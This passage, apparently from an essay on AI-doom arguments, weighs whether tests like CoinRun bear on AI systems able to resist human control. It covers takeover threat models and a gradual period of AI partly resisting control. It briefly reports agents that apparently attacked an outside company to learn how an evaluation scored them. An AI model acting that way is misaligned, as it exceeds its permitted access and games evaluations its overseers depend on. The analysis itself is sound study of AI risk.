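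The weak version is easier to test, and it has passed tests it could have failed, in CoinRun and in the experiment with the partner that visited the spheres in the wrong order. No one has tested what a system does when it could get what it wants despite human opposition. Yudkowsky and Soares say that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, replies that they don't make clear why the two regimes should differ so sharply.

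If there is no clean break, evidence should arrive gradually. Barnett and colleagues expect a long period in which AI systems, like large companies, can resist control in some circumstances but not in others, and they think developers will use that period to find and fix problems. It would also test S.K.'s reply, because systems would begin to have some of the options they now lack. The agents that attacked an outside company, apparently to understand how an evaluation scored them, may be an early case. They did more damage than an agent that runs past a coin, but the attack seems to have been aimed at getting information about a test, not control over people.
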